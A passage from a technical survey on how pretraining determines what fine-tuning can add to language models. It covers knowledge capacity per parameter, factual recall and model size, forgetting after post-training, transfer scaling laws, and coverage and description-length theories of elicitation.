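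Fan and colleagues think that SFT reorganises how models handle language tasks such as MNLI. The OLMo-1B results suggest a simpler explanation, that small base models may be unable to do MNLI at all before fine-tuning. The differences between their scores would then be mostly random and couldn't predict anything. A low correlation would show that the test is uninformative for base models, and we could infer little from it about how much they have learned.

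### Changing the content of pretraining instead of its amount

If the choice of data changes what a model can do after fine-tuning, better-chosen data should replace some compute. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 160 billion tokens of general text scored 6.0% on a corrected version of GSM8K after SFT. When a mathematics stage of 50 billion more tokens, 42 billion of them mathematical, was added before SFT, the model scored 21.0%. The added stage raised pretraining compute by 31% and more than tripled the score. By contrast, doubling the general pretraining of a model that also had the mathematics stage raised its average mathematics score only from 12.8% to 14.1%.

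The best amount of general text to include is less certain. With the total fixed at 50 billion tokens, scores were 19.3% with no general text, 16.2% with 1.6 billion tokens of it, 21.0% with 8 billion and 15.2% with 16 billion. This irregular pattern suggests that scores vary randomly by several points, but not enough to explain a jump from 6% to 21%.

In specialised pretraining, a developer mixes a small specialist dataset into the general pretraining text, repeats it many times, and then fine-tunes on it as usual. Experiments from March 2026 used datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs. They made up no more than 5% of the 200 billion pretraining tokens. The table compares the results with those of ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same data.

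| Subject | Pretraining tokens saved for the same final loss | Share of the gap between 1 and 3 billion parameters closed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 29% | 23% |
| Music notation | 43% | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 36% | 133% |

On proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model with specialised pretraining had a lower loss than an ordinary model with three times the compute. The benefit was greatest for subjects that are rare in web text. Repeating the data more often during fine-tuning could not match this benefit, because the models began to overfit after about five passes. When the specialist examples were mixed with general text in pretraining, the models could see them more than 30 times and still improve. Losses differed by 2% or less, but accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics problems rose by up to six points.

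Later fine-tuning also causes less forgetting when a model has seen post-training data early. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when post-training data was mixed into pretraining, models with 135 million parameters could reach a lower loss on a further task while forgetting less of what they had learned in both pretraining and post-training.

A developer without a specialist dataset can still select general text that suits a task, for example with the benchmark-based classifier described earlier. But text that helps a small model may not help a larger one. Fan and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu, web text filtered for educational value, with a more general web collection. The filtered text raised accuracy on MNLI and similar tests by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion. It helped on science questions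 at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points respectively.

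## Whether fine-tuning can add knowledge that pretraining left out

A developer can't change a finished base model's pretraining text, but can train the model on more text. How well this works depends on what the new text teaches. A model that learns to check its work can do so on any problem, but learning when one bridge opened doesn't help it date other bridges. SFT often adds little on benchmarks that reward broad factual knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, base models already scored close to the attainable boundary, and imitating ChatGPT did not improve scores on MMLU.

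### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge small models store by training them only on short biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, so a university from a list of 300 carries about 8.2 bits, and all of one person's details carry 47.6.

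They then calculated how many bits each model had stored per parameter:

R = [N · log₂(N₀ / e^(p₁)) + N · log₂(S₀ / e^(p₂))] / P

- N is the number of people and P is the number of parameters.
- N₀ is the number of possible names, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of details.
- p₁ is the model's average loss on a person's name, and p₂ is its average loss on that person's details.

A model that has learned nothing about the details can only guess among the S₀ combinations, so its loss p₂ is ln S₀ and the second term is zero. A model that predicts every detail perfectly has a p₂ of zero and is counted as storing all 47.6 bits per person.

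Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store two bits per parameter, and stored about one bit per parameter with 100 exposures. An exposure is any sentence that states the fact, in any wording. When seven of every eight training tokens came from useless "junk" biographies, models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge at 100 exposures, but only 1.3 times less at 1,000. Rare facts in web text are similar, because a model sees them few times among a lot of other text.

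### What a fine-tuning set could cover

Suppose a test draws its questions at random from a pool of 10 million facts, and a base model knows 60% of them. A developer fine-tunes the model on 50,000 examples, each stating a different fact chosen at random from the same pool. The model already knows about 60% of those facts, so only about 20,000 are new to it. Even if fine-tuning teaches the model all 20,000, its score rises from 60% to about 60.2%, or two more correct answers on a 1,000-question test.

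If the pool contains only 5,000 facts, such as the specifications of one company's products, the same number of examples could state every fact ten times, and the score could in principle rise by the full 40 points. Fine-tuning can therefore add a lot of knowledge on a narrow subject and still barely change the score on a broad test.

### Factual recall and model size

Larger models recall more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with about 1,300 questions whose answers a model can't deduce, such as the founding years of obscure museums. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points, and size explained 91% of the variance in scores.

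Li also estimated how quickly scores rose over time among models of the same size, using releases from September 2023 to June 2026:

| Benchmark | Change per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|
| Li's factual questions | +0.13 points |
| SimpleQA (short, difficult factual questions) | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | +1.99 points |

Neither of the two purely factual tests showed a clear improvement, although the SimpleQA estimate is based on only ten models. Developers changed both pretraining and post-training during these years, and often trained newer models on more tokens. If any of these changes had let models of a given size recall many more facts, scores should have risen. Parameter count may therefore predict recall of rare facts better than total pretraining compute does.

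The test exaggerates how strongly scores depend on model size, because Li used six models of increasing size to grade the questions by difficulty and dropped any question that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. The scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so the test underestimates the knowledge of models that often refuse. The estimate of change over time is also uncertain, and the data are consistent with a gain of up to four points a year.

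Other tests show better recall in larger models. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 13% in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to 53% in one with 12 billion, and from 28% in a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters to 64% in one with 14 billion. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), model size and the amount of training text on a topic together explained 60% of the variance in how well 16 models recalled scholarly references. Larger models did better mainly on less-cited topics.

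A mixture-of-experts model can store much more knowledge than its pretraining compute suggests. Among the 41 such models that Li tested, total parameters explained 67% of the variance, while the parameters used per token explained 41%. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model of the same total size, although it used 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

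How a developer divides compute between model size and training tokens also matters. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets to find the best model size for each skill. Questions about knowledge favoured larger models trained on fewer tokens, while programming favoured smaller models trained on more. When the researchers varied the shares of factual text and code at the smallest budget, knowledge still needed more parameters than code at equal shares of the training data. They suggest that this is because facts are harder to compress.

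Two base models trained with equal compute can therefore have different strengths before fine-tuning. The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and their knowledge tests included SQuAD, where the passage in the prompt contains the answer.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

Fine-tuning could still raise a factual score by helping a model recall facts it has already stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how many such facts there are, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the text that precedes it in the article, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first show but not which band played its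 first show at that club.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. This suggests that a large model has many more stored facts for fine-tuning to bring out than a small one.

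Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from how the two terms are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two prompts, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of success on each prompt and question, 99% of facts would count as encoded but only 66% as known.

Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning-optimised models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

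*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compares factual accuracy before and after post-training, with models answering directly. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Benchmark | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% | 29.5% | 46.4% |
| PopQA | 23.5% | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% |

SFT changed scores on the first three benchmarks by between −1 and +6 points, both for this model and for similar-sized OLMo and Qwen models. Reinforcement learning helped more. It rewards answers that the model produces, so it probably improved recall of stored facts, though better formatting may also have contributed. On SimpleQA, neither method changed any of the three models' scores by as much as one point. These models probably never stored most of the obscure facts that SimpleQA tests.

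A model's behaviour on SimpleQA can change a lot while its score stays low. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), the starting model declined to answer 81% of the questions and got 3.4% right. After the SFT stage of a method called FAITH, the model declined almost none, got 4.6% right, and got nearly all the rest wrong.

### Teaching new facts with question-and-answer examples

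Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied what happens when SFT examples contain facts the model doesn't know (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024). They sampled 170 answers to each question from a PaLM 2 base model and classed a fact as unknown if none of them was correct. They then built datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and trained the model on each for up to 50 passes.

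The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it could answer every training question, but it had become worse at questions about other facts. The researchers summarised the pattern with a regression:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

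K is the number of known examples the model has learned to answer, as a share of the whole dataset, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the examples are known and the model has learned all of those but none of the unknown ones, its predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. If it also learns the unknown ones, predicted accuracy falls to about 36.4%.

The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown to the base model. Accuracy on questions the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Training on the locations of places also made the model worse at unrelated questions, such as who founded an organisation.

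Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. When they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model still answered stayed at 61.8% however long they trained it. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't rule out interference between new and old facts, because the replacement also removed the new facts from the dataset. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) recreates the experiment and treats the errors as forgetting. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

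The original experiment used only one model and short answers. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) tested five models and found that factual accuracy peaked at 240 examples and often fell as the dataset grew. With 1,920 examples, accuracy depended heavily on how reliably the model could produce the facts in them before fine-tuning.

This suggests choosing examples that match what the base model knows. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) applies the idea to longer answers, where SFT improved factual reliability by avoiding new facts. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model fine-tuned on answers rewritten to fit its existing knowledge produced a higher share of supported claims than the official OLMo 3 versions that had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning.

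### Removing a subject from pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested more directly whether fine-tuning can replace missing pretraining. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they replaced documents related to a sensitive scientific subject with other text, so the filtered and unfiltered models had the same pretraining compute. The filtered models were much weaker than the unfiltered ones on that subject and about as good on general benchmarks.

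The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject. That is a lot for SFT, 400 times as much as the LIMA dataset, but only 0.05% of the amount used in pretraining. The filtered models remained substantially weaker than a model whose pretraining data included the subject. This amount of fine-tuning was not enough, but the experiment does not rule out that more would be. Because the models differed only in their pretraining data, the experiment also shows that equal pretraining compute does not guarantee equal results after fine-tuning.

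When a prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. Retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the prompt, rely on this ability. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval with models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters. Even when the passages came from the model's own pretraining data, retrieval kept 72% to 92% of the benefit it had with new text. Models therefore encounter much more useful information in pretraining than they can later produce unaided. Retrieval doesn't remove the advantage of pretraining, though, because on multiple-choice tests it usually raised accuracy more for larger models with more pretraining.

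### Restating a small corpus many times

Successful attempts to add knowledge mostly use many versions of the same material. In synthetic continued pretraining, a language model turns a small collection of documents into a much larger and more varied one, and the developer continues pretraining on the result. Yang developed one such method, EntiGraph, but also argues in a dissertation that post-training cannot bring out what pretraining never supplied. That claim is compatible with EntiGraph if continued pretraining counts as pretraining, but then little follows from the claim about what a developer can add to a finished model.

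Variety matters because a model can memorise a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model that had seen only one version of each biography could recite the text but answer almost no questions about it. Rewriting also takes little extra capacity. Models trained on 40 versions of each biography stored nearly as many bits per parameter as models trained on biographies built from sentence templates.

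*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) finds a similar effect in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained some models on repeated copies of the same statement of a fact, and others on restatements, questions and implications. They then asked new questions and graded the answers both strictly and leniently. With repeated statements, strict accuracy was 26 to 28 points below lenient accuracy, because many answers were only approximately right. With varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

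The benefit of paraphrasing also depends on model size. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that repeating the original text helped for up to about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply. Adding paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. At 1 billion parameters, paraphrasing slightly hurt performance. So even when a developer supplies the missing facts, a larger base model may learn them better.

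In narrow domains, ordinary SFT can also add facts. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) studies housing law and drug information, and one of its tests checks whether models have learned deliberately altered facts, which pretraining can't have taught them. Its method corrected more of the model's mistakes than the alternatives did. The improvement came partly from learning specific facts and partly from getting better at guessing plausible values.

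One difficulty is that only a small part of a typical training answer states the fact. The tokens that stated the facts made up 14.9% of the trained text in the drug dataset and 0.9% to 5.1% in the others.

These results contradict the literal claim that fine-tuning can't add knowledge. The practical question is how much text it takes.

### When fine-tuning becomes continued pretraining

There is no sharp boundary between the two. Both train a model to predict the next token, though SFT usually counts only the tokens in the answer. The difference is mostly in the form and amount of data, and the storage experiments allow a rough estimate of the amount. Suppose a new fact needs 100 exposures of 20 tokens each, or 2,000 tokens in all:

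| New facts | Tokens needed | Share of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 million | 0.00007% |
| 1 million | 2 billion | 0.013% |
| 200 million | 400 billion | 2.7% |

Five thousand facts fit easily into an SFT dataset. Teaching a model a million facts would raise its score on the earlier 10-million-fact test by 10 points, but would take more than three times as much text as the 600-million-token fine-tuning run in the opening section. Teaching it 200 million facts would take four times as much text as one of the 100-billion-token midtraining mixes for Olmo 3. At about 8 bits each, those 200 million facts would fill a tenth of the storage capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, assuming two bits per parameter. By this estimate, knowledge training starts to resemble continued pretraining somewhere between hundreds of millions and tens of billions of tokens.

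The figure of 100 exposures comes from small models trained from scratch, and a large pretrained model may need fewer. Even at 100 exposures each, training on a million facts takes very little compute compared with pretraining. It is harder to find a million facts that the model lacks, write each one up in many ways, and train on them without damaging what the model already knows.

### Forgetting

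Average scores can hide this damage, because a model may forget some facts while becoming better at recalling others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared individual answers before and after post-training for nearly 30 pairs of models. They counted the share of questions that went from right to wrong, F, and subtracted the share expected from guessing:

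F_true = F − (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

Here a and b are the model's accuracy before and after training, and k is the number of answer options. Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test both before and after fine-tuning, with 12% of answers changing from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 3 percentage points, of the right-to-wrong changes, so the model has forgotten the answers to about 9% of the questions even though its score is the same.

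Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting (moderate means 10% to 20% of questions). Scores fell most on questions about culture and general knowledge and improved most clearly in mathematics. Training base models on reasoning produced larger gains in mathematics and logic, but it also caused moderate forgetting of knowledge and high forgetting of culture. This helps explain why SFT often raises mathematics scores but leaves scores on knowledge benchmarks almost unchanged.

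Larger models forgot less after instruction tuning, so they may keep more of any improvement in recall. But some of the apparent forgetting may be temporary. Harmon and colleagues gave base models solved examples and tuned models only an instruction to reason. They point out that a tuned model may answer wrongly because the new prompt failed to bring out a fact the model still stores.

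## Theories of why fine-tuning depends on the base model

Pretraining affects how many fine-tuning examples a model needs, how much it improves and how much it forgets. Researchers have offered several explanations. One is that pretraining substitutes for some of the fine-tuning data a model would otherwise need, and another is based on how often the base model already produces good answers. Two more use quantities measured in bits, namely the length of the shortest program that makes a model do a task well and the amount of information a model absorbs from its training examples. The explanations imply different predictions about when fine-tuning should fail.

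### Pretraining as saved data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much fine-tuning data pretraining saves. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code, some from scratch and others after pretraining on ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch, and called this amount the effective data transferred. It was about 300 million characters for a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python.

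When fine-tuning data was scarce, the saving followed a power law:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters.
- D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, in characters.
- N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings.
- k, α and β are fitted values. For models pretrained on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula gives these savings:

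| Python used for fine-tuning | Effective data transferred | Characters saved per character used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million characters | 600 million | 600 |
| 10 million characters | 910 million | 91 |
| 100 million characters | 1.4 billion | 14 |

The total saving grows much more slowly than the fine-tuning data. Ten times more Python multiplies the saving by 10^0.18, or about 1.5, so the saving per character falls to less than a sixth of what it was. A likely reason is that the two kinds of training overlap. Python files contain English comments and descriptive names, which a model trained on text can already predict. A model with plenty of Python would learn to predict them anyway, so pretraining saves less per character.

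The same exponents may explain why the base model matters so much when fine-tuning data is scarce and nearly all of the model's effective data comes from pretraining. Ten times more Python fine-tuning data increases the effective data about 1.5-fold, while a model ten times larger increases it 2.4-fold. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, making the model ten times larger helps roughly as much as using 100 times more fine-tuning data.

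How much data pretraining transfers depends on how closely it resembles the task. The researchers also pretrained models on an equal mix of text and code in languages other than Python. This raised k to 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096, but β stayed at 0.38. With almost no Python to fine-tune on, the mixed pretraining transferred about 11 times as much data as text alone. With 100 million characters of Python, the ratio calculated from the formula is only 2.4. Better-matched pretraining therefore helps most when a developer has few fine-tuning examples.

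This theory predicts that enough fine-tuning data will make pretraining unnecessary for a model of a given size. With more than 100 million characters of Python, the study's smallest models, which had 1 million parameters, even did worse after pretraining than when trained from scratch. The researchers call this effect ossification, but they did little to adjust the training settings for fine-tuning, and better settings might have removed it. Larger models might also behave differently.

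The study measured loss on one programming language and fine-tuned by continuing ordinary next-token training instead of using questions and answers. Its formula has no term for the length of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) varies the number of pretraining steps and the amount of fine-tuning data, and fits the loss directly.

Hernandez and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the effect of a few examples in a prompt. By this estimate, 300 characters of Python multiplied the effective data by 2.8 for a text-trained model the size of GPT-3, adding the equivalent of over 600 million characters. The examples can't contain that much information about Python, so they must mostly help the model use what it has already learned. The estimate is speculative because it extends the formula to models about 100 times larger and datasets about 100,000 times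 smaller than those in their experiments.

### Coverage of good answers

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from the answers a base model can already produce. They study Best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N answers and a scoring rule picks the best one. If the rule always picks a correct answer when at least one of the N is correct, the success rate is pass@N.

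A single attempt at a long solution may rarely succeed. The table covers the earlier example of a ten-step problem, where the model must get every step right, under the assumption that steps are independent.

| Success per step | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.3% | 62% |

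Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right. If that chance is 0.9, the model needs six attempts for a 90% chance of at least one correct solution. If it is 0.5, the model needs about 2,360. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since it can only reward a correct solution if the model produces one.

The example also shows why the gain from training can rise and then fall as base models improve. Suppose training halves the error rate of every step. A model with 50% accuracy per step improves to 75%, and its score rises from 0.1% to 5.6%. A model with 90% accuracy per step improves to 95%, and its score rises by 25 points. A model with 99% accuracy per step gains less than five points, because it already solved 90% of the problems.

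Chen and colleagues measure this potential with the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from a reference source, π is the source's probability for y, and π̂ is the model's probability for y. If a solution has a probability of 1 in 100 under the source and 1 in 100,000 under the model, the ratio is 1,000, so the solution counts as missed when N is 100 but not when N is 10,000. Cov_N is the share of the source's responses that the model misses, so a lower value is better.

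Good coverage is provably both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work. When the number of samples is proportional to N, the model falls short of the reference source by roughly Cov_N.

### Why a lower loss can mislead

Cross-entropy, the usual pretraining loss, is an average, while success with many samples depends on how often the model gives good responses far too little probability. KL divergence is the model's average excess loss compared with a perfect copy of the source. Suppose two hypothetical models both have a KL divergence of 5 nats per response. The first gives every response a probability about 148 times too low. The second matches the source exactly on 90% of responses but gives the other 10% probabilities e^50 times too low. If a response counts as missed when its probability is more than N times too low, then at N = 10 the first model misses every response and the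 second misses 10%. At N = 1,000, the first misses none and the second still misses 10%.

Average loss per token is harder to interpret for long responses because small differences add up. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Under the general bound that links loss to coverage, the number of samples needed is roughly e^(KL/ε), where KL is the total excess loss and ε is the acceptable failure rate. For a 10% failure rate, that is e^100, or about 10^43 samples. Real models need far fewer, so the bound is much too pessimistic.

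Chen and colleagues' main theorem explains why models do better than the bound suggests. In simplified form:

Cov_N ≲ (1 / log N) · (fine complexity / n) + (coarse complexity / n)

n is the number of training examples. The two complexity terms measure how many different models the training could have produced. The first counts models as different even if they differ only slightly, while the second requires a large difference. The response length doesn't appear explicitly, and the first term shrinks as N grows. Ordinary next-token training can therefore give good coverage while the total loss on long responses is still high.

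For example, suppose a rare response makes up one in 1,000 responses from the source but never appears in the training data. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite, even though the model still covers the other 99.9% of responses.

The theorem assumes that one of the possible models exactly matches the source of the data and that training finds the best fit to it. For stochastic gradient descent, a basic training method, the researchers prove in a simplified setting that coverage can get worse as responses get longer. Rescaling the training updates removes this dependence on length.

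The theory predicts that choosing a checkpoint by its loss will sometimes select the wrong one. The researchers tested this on a small graph-reasoning task. KL divergence improved throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted pass@N better when N was large. Testing the theory on ordinary language models is harder because nobody knows the true probabilities of the responses in web text. Distillation would allow a more direct test, since the teacher model's probabilities are available.

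### Which kinds of post-training the theorem covers

The link between coverage and success has been proven for Best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that current methods can fail without coverage, but leave open the minimum conditions for success.

They treat supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, as learning from examples, so their theorem can describe how well a model learns to cover the answers in its fine-tuning data. The theorem doesn't show that the base model must already give those answers a reasonable probability. Fine-tuning on a teacher's solution raises that solution's probability even if the base model would never have sampled it, so a base model's poor coverage doesn't set a proven limit on what it can learn from outside answers.

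This fits the distillation results of Kim and colleagues, in which DeepSeek's student model solved problems that its base model had not. Coverage better explains the limits of models that learn from their own attempts than those of models that learn from a teacher.

The definition is also stricter than many benchmarks because it applies to the whole response, including the reasoning, while a benchmark usually checks only the final answer. A model may reach the right answer through reasoning that the reference source rarely uses, so its coverage of correct answers can be better than its coverage of complete solutions.

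### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues turned the superficial alignment hypothesis into a statement about program length. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score:

C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score of P on task T ≥ δ }

They then ask how short the program can be if it can use a pretrained model's weights without counting them toward its length. Without a pretrained model, a program that solves grade-school math problems would have to be very long, because it would have to handle both language and arithmetic. With a good base model, the program only has to make the model do the task. They restate the hypothesis as the claim that pretraining makes the programs for many complex tasks much shorter.

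Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers built working programs and measured their lengths. Some programs stored a prompt, some stored fine-tuning examples and trained the model on them before answering the test questions, and others stored the weights of a small adapter such as LoRA. The researchers used the base model itself to compress the prompts and examples. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model predicts well takes up less space. The measured length didn't include Python libraries or the compute needed to find or run the program.

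The researchers tested base models from the SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 families. Without adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 545-byte program raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

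The shortest programs were mostly prompts, so much of the apparent gain over a zero-shot baseline needs no fine-tuning at all.

Pretraining made high scores possible, and post-training made them reachable with much shorter programs. The best program for a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B model scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. The pretrained model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the score. The post-training data included the GSM8K training set, which may explain part of that change.

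### The reply on slow saturation

Raghavendra et al. and Nathan Lambert had objected that a superficial change should reach its full effect quickly, yet accuracy keeps rising with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne et al. reply that the definition should include the target score. A model may need very little information to reach 70% on a task but a great deal to reach 95%, so slow improvement near the top is compatible with a large early gain from a short program.

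The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The researchers compare whole curves rather than setting a threshold for a short program or a high score. Their estimates are also upper limits on the shortest length, so failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. A task would count against the hypothesis if using a pretrained model did nothing to shorten the program the task needed, as should happen with a table of random numbers. The hypothesis would fail in general if most useful tasks were like this.

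Some of the upper limits are probably very loose. SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the full weights of a 3-billion-parameter model. The compressed training dataset was only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or 3.75 megabytes. If the weights came from training on that dataset, a program could store the data and repeat the training to get the same weights, using over 1,000 times less storage.

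### Information absorbed during training

A short program shows that a little information is enough, but it doesn't show how much a particular fine-tuning run teaches. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for this:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. The loss in bits equals the length of the message needed to send the right answer to someone with a copy of the model. Excess description length (EDL) is therefore the number of extra bits needed to send the training answers because the model was still learning.

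Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and each model's loss falls from 6 bits to 1 bit. The first model's loss drops to 1 bit after one example, so its EDL is 6 + 999 − 1,000 = 5 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily and averages 3.5 bits, so its EDL is 3,500 − 1,000 = 2,500 bits. Although both models start and finish with the same loss, the first model's training looks like elicitation and the second's looks like acquisition, which Donoway and colleagues call teaching.

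Their theory predicts that if fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has, EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. If fine-tuning teaches a new ability, EDL per example should rise at first, because the model needs to see several parts of the skill before it can use them together. For a skill with 1,000 equally common parts, a model would need about 7,500 random examples to see every part at least once.

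The researchers report that they found these patterns in experiments with Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models. When they shuffled the answers at random, EDL fell to almost zero, as it should when there is nothing general to learn. When they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication, it needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn the main task. This reduction is a large part of the evidence for the distinction between elicitation and teaching.

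EDL can combine learning the answer format with learning the task, because a model may quickly learn how to present an answer and only later learn how to find it. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. EDL also depends on the training method, so it isn't a fixed property of a base model and a task.

### Counting trained parameters

Training very few parameters also limits how much information fine-tuning can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny share of the billions in a typical model. *Bits That Count*, which uses EDL, reports that elicitation sometimes needed only a few bits from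 a single example.

The training method makes a large difference. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by adjusting a small set of numbers that control fixed patterns of change throughout the model. The model scored 76% before this training.

| Parameters trained | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
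| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because SFT makes a model fit every token of a solution, including wording that has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, k attempts at a problem provide at most k bits of feedback, all of it about whether the answers are right.

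If so, an SFT dataset can contain far more information than the model needs to learn. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, which suggests that a very short program can produce most of the gain, even though SFT didn't find it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' estimates likewise depend on how well their methods search for short programs.

The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so it may have learned much of the needed ability earlier. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models on GSM8K, and noted that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Gains from a tiny update can reflect familiarity with the test task as well as general reasoning ability.

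*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* tests whether the base model affects how well a small amount of fine-tuning elicits reasoning. Fine-tuning on 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 substantially improved the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct model. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. Training only 0.03% as many parameters also improved 32-billion-parameter models, so larger models' greater capacity to store new information can't fully explain their gains.

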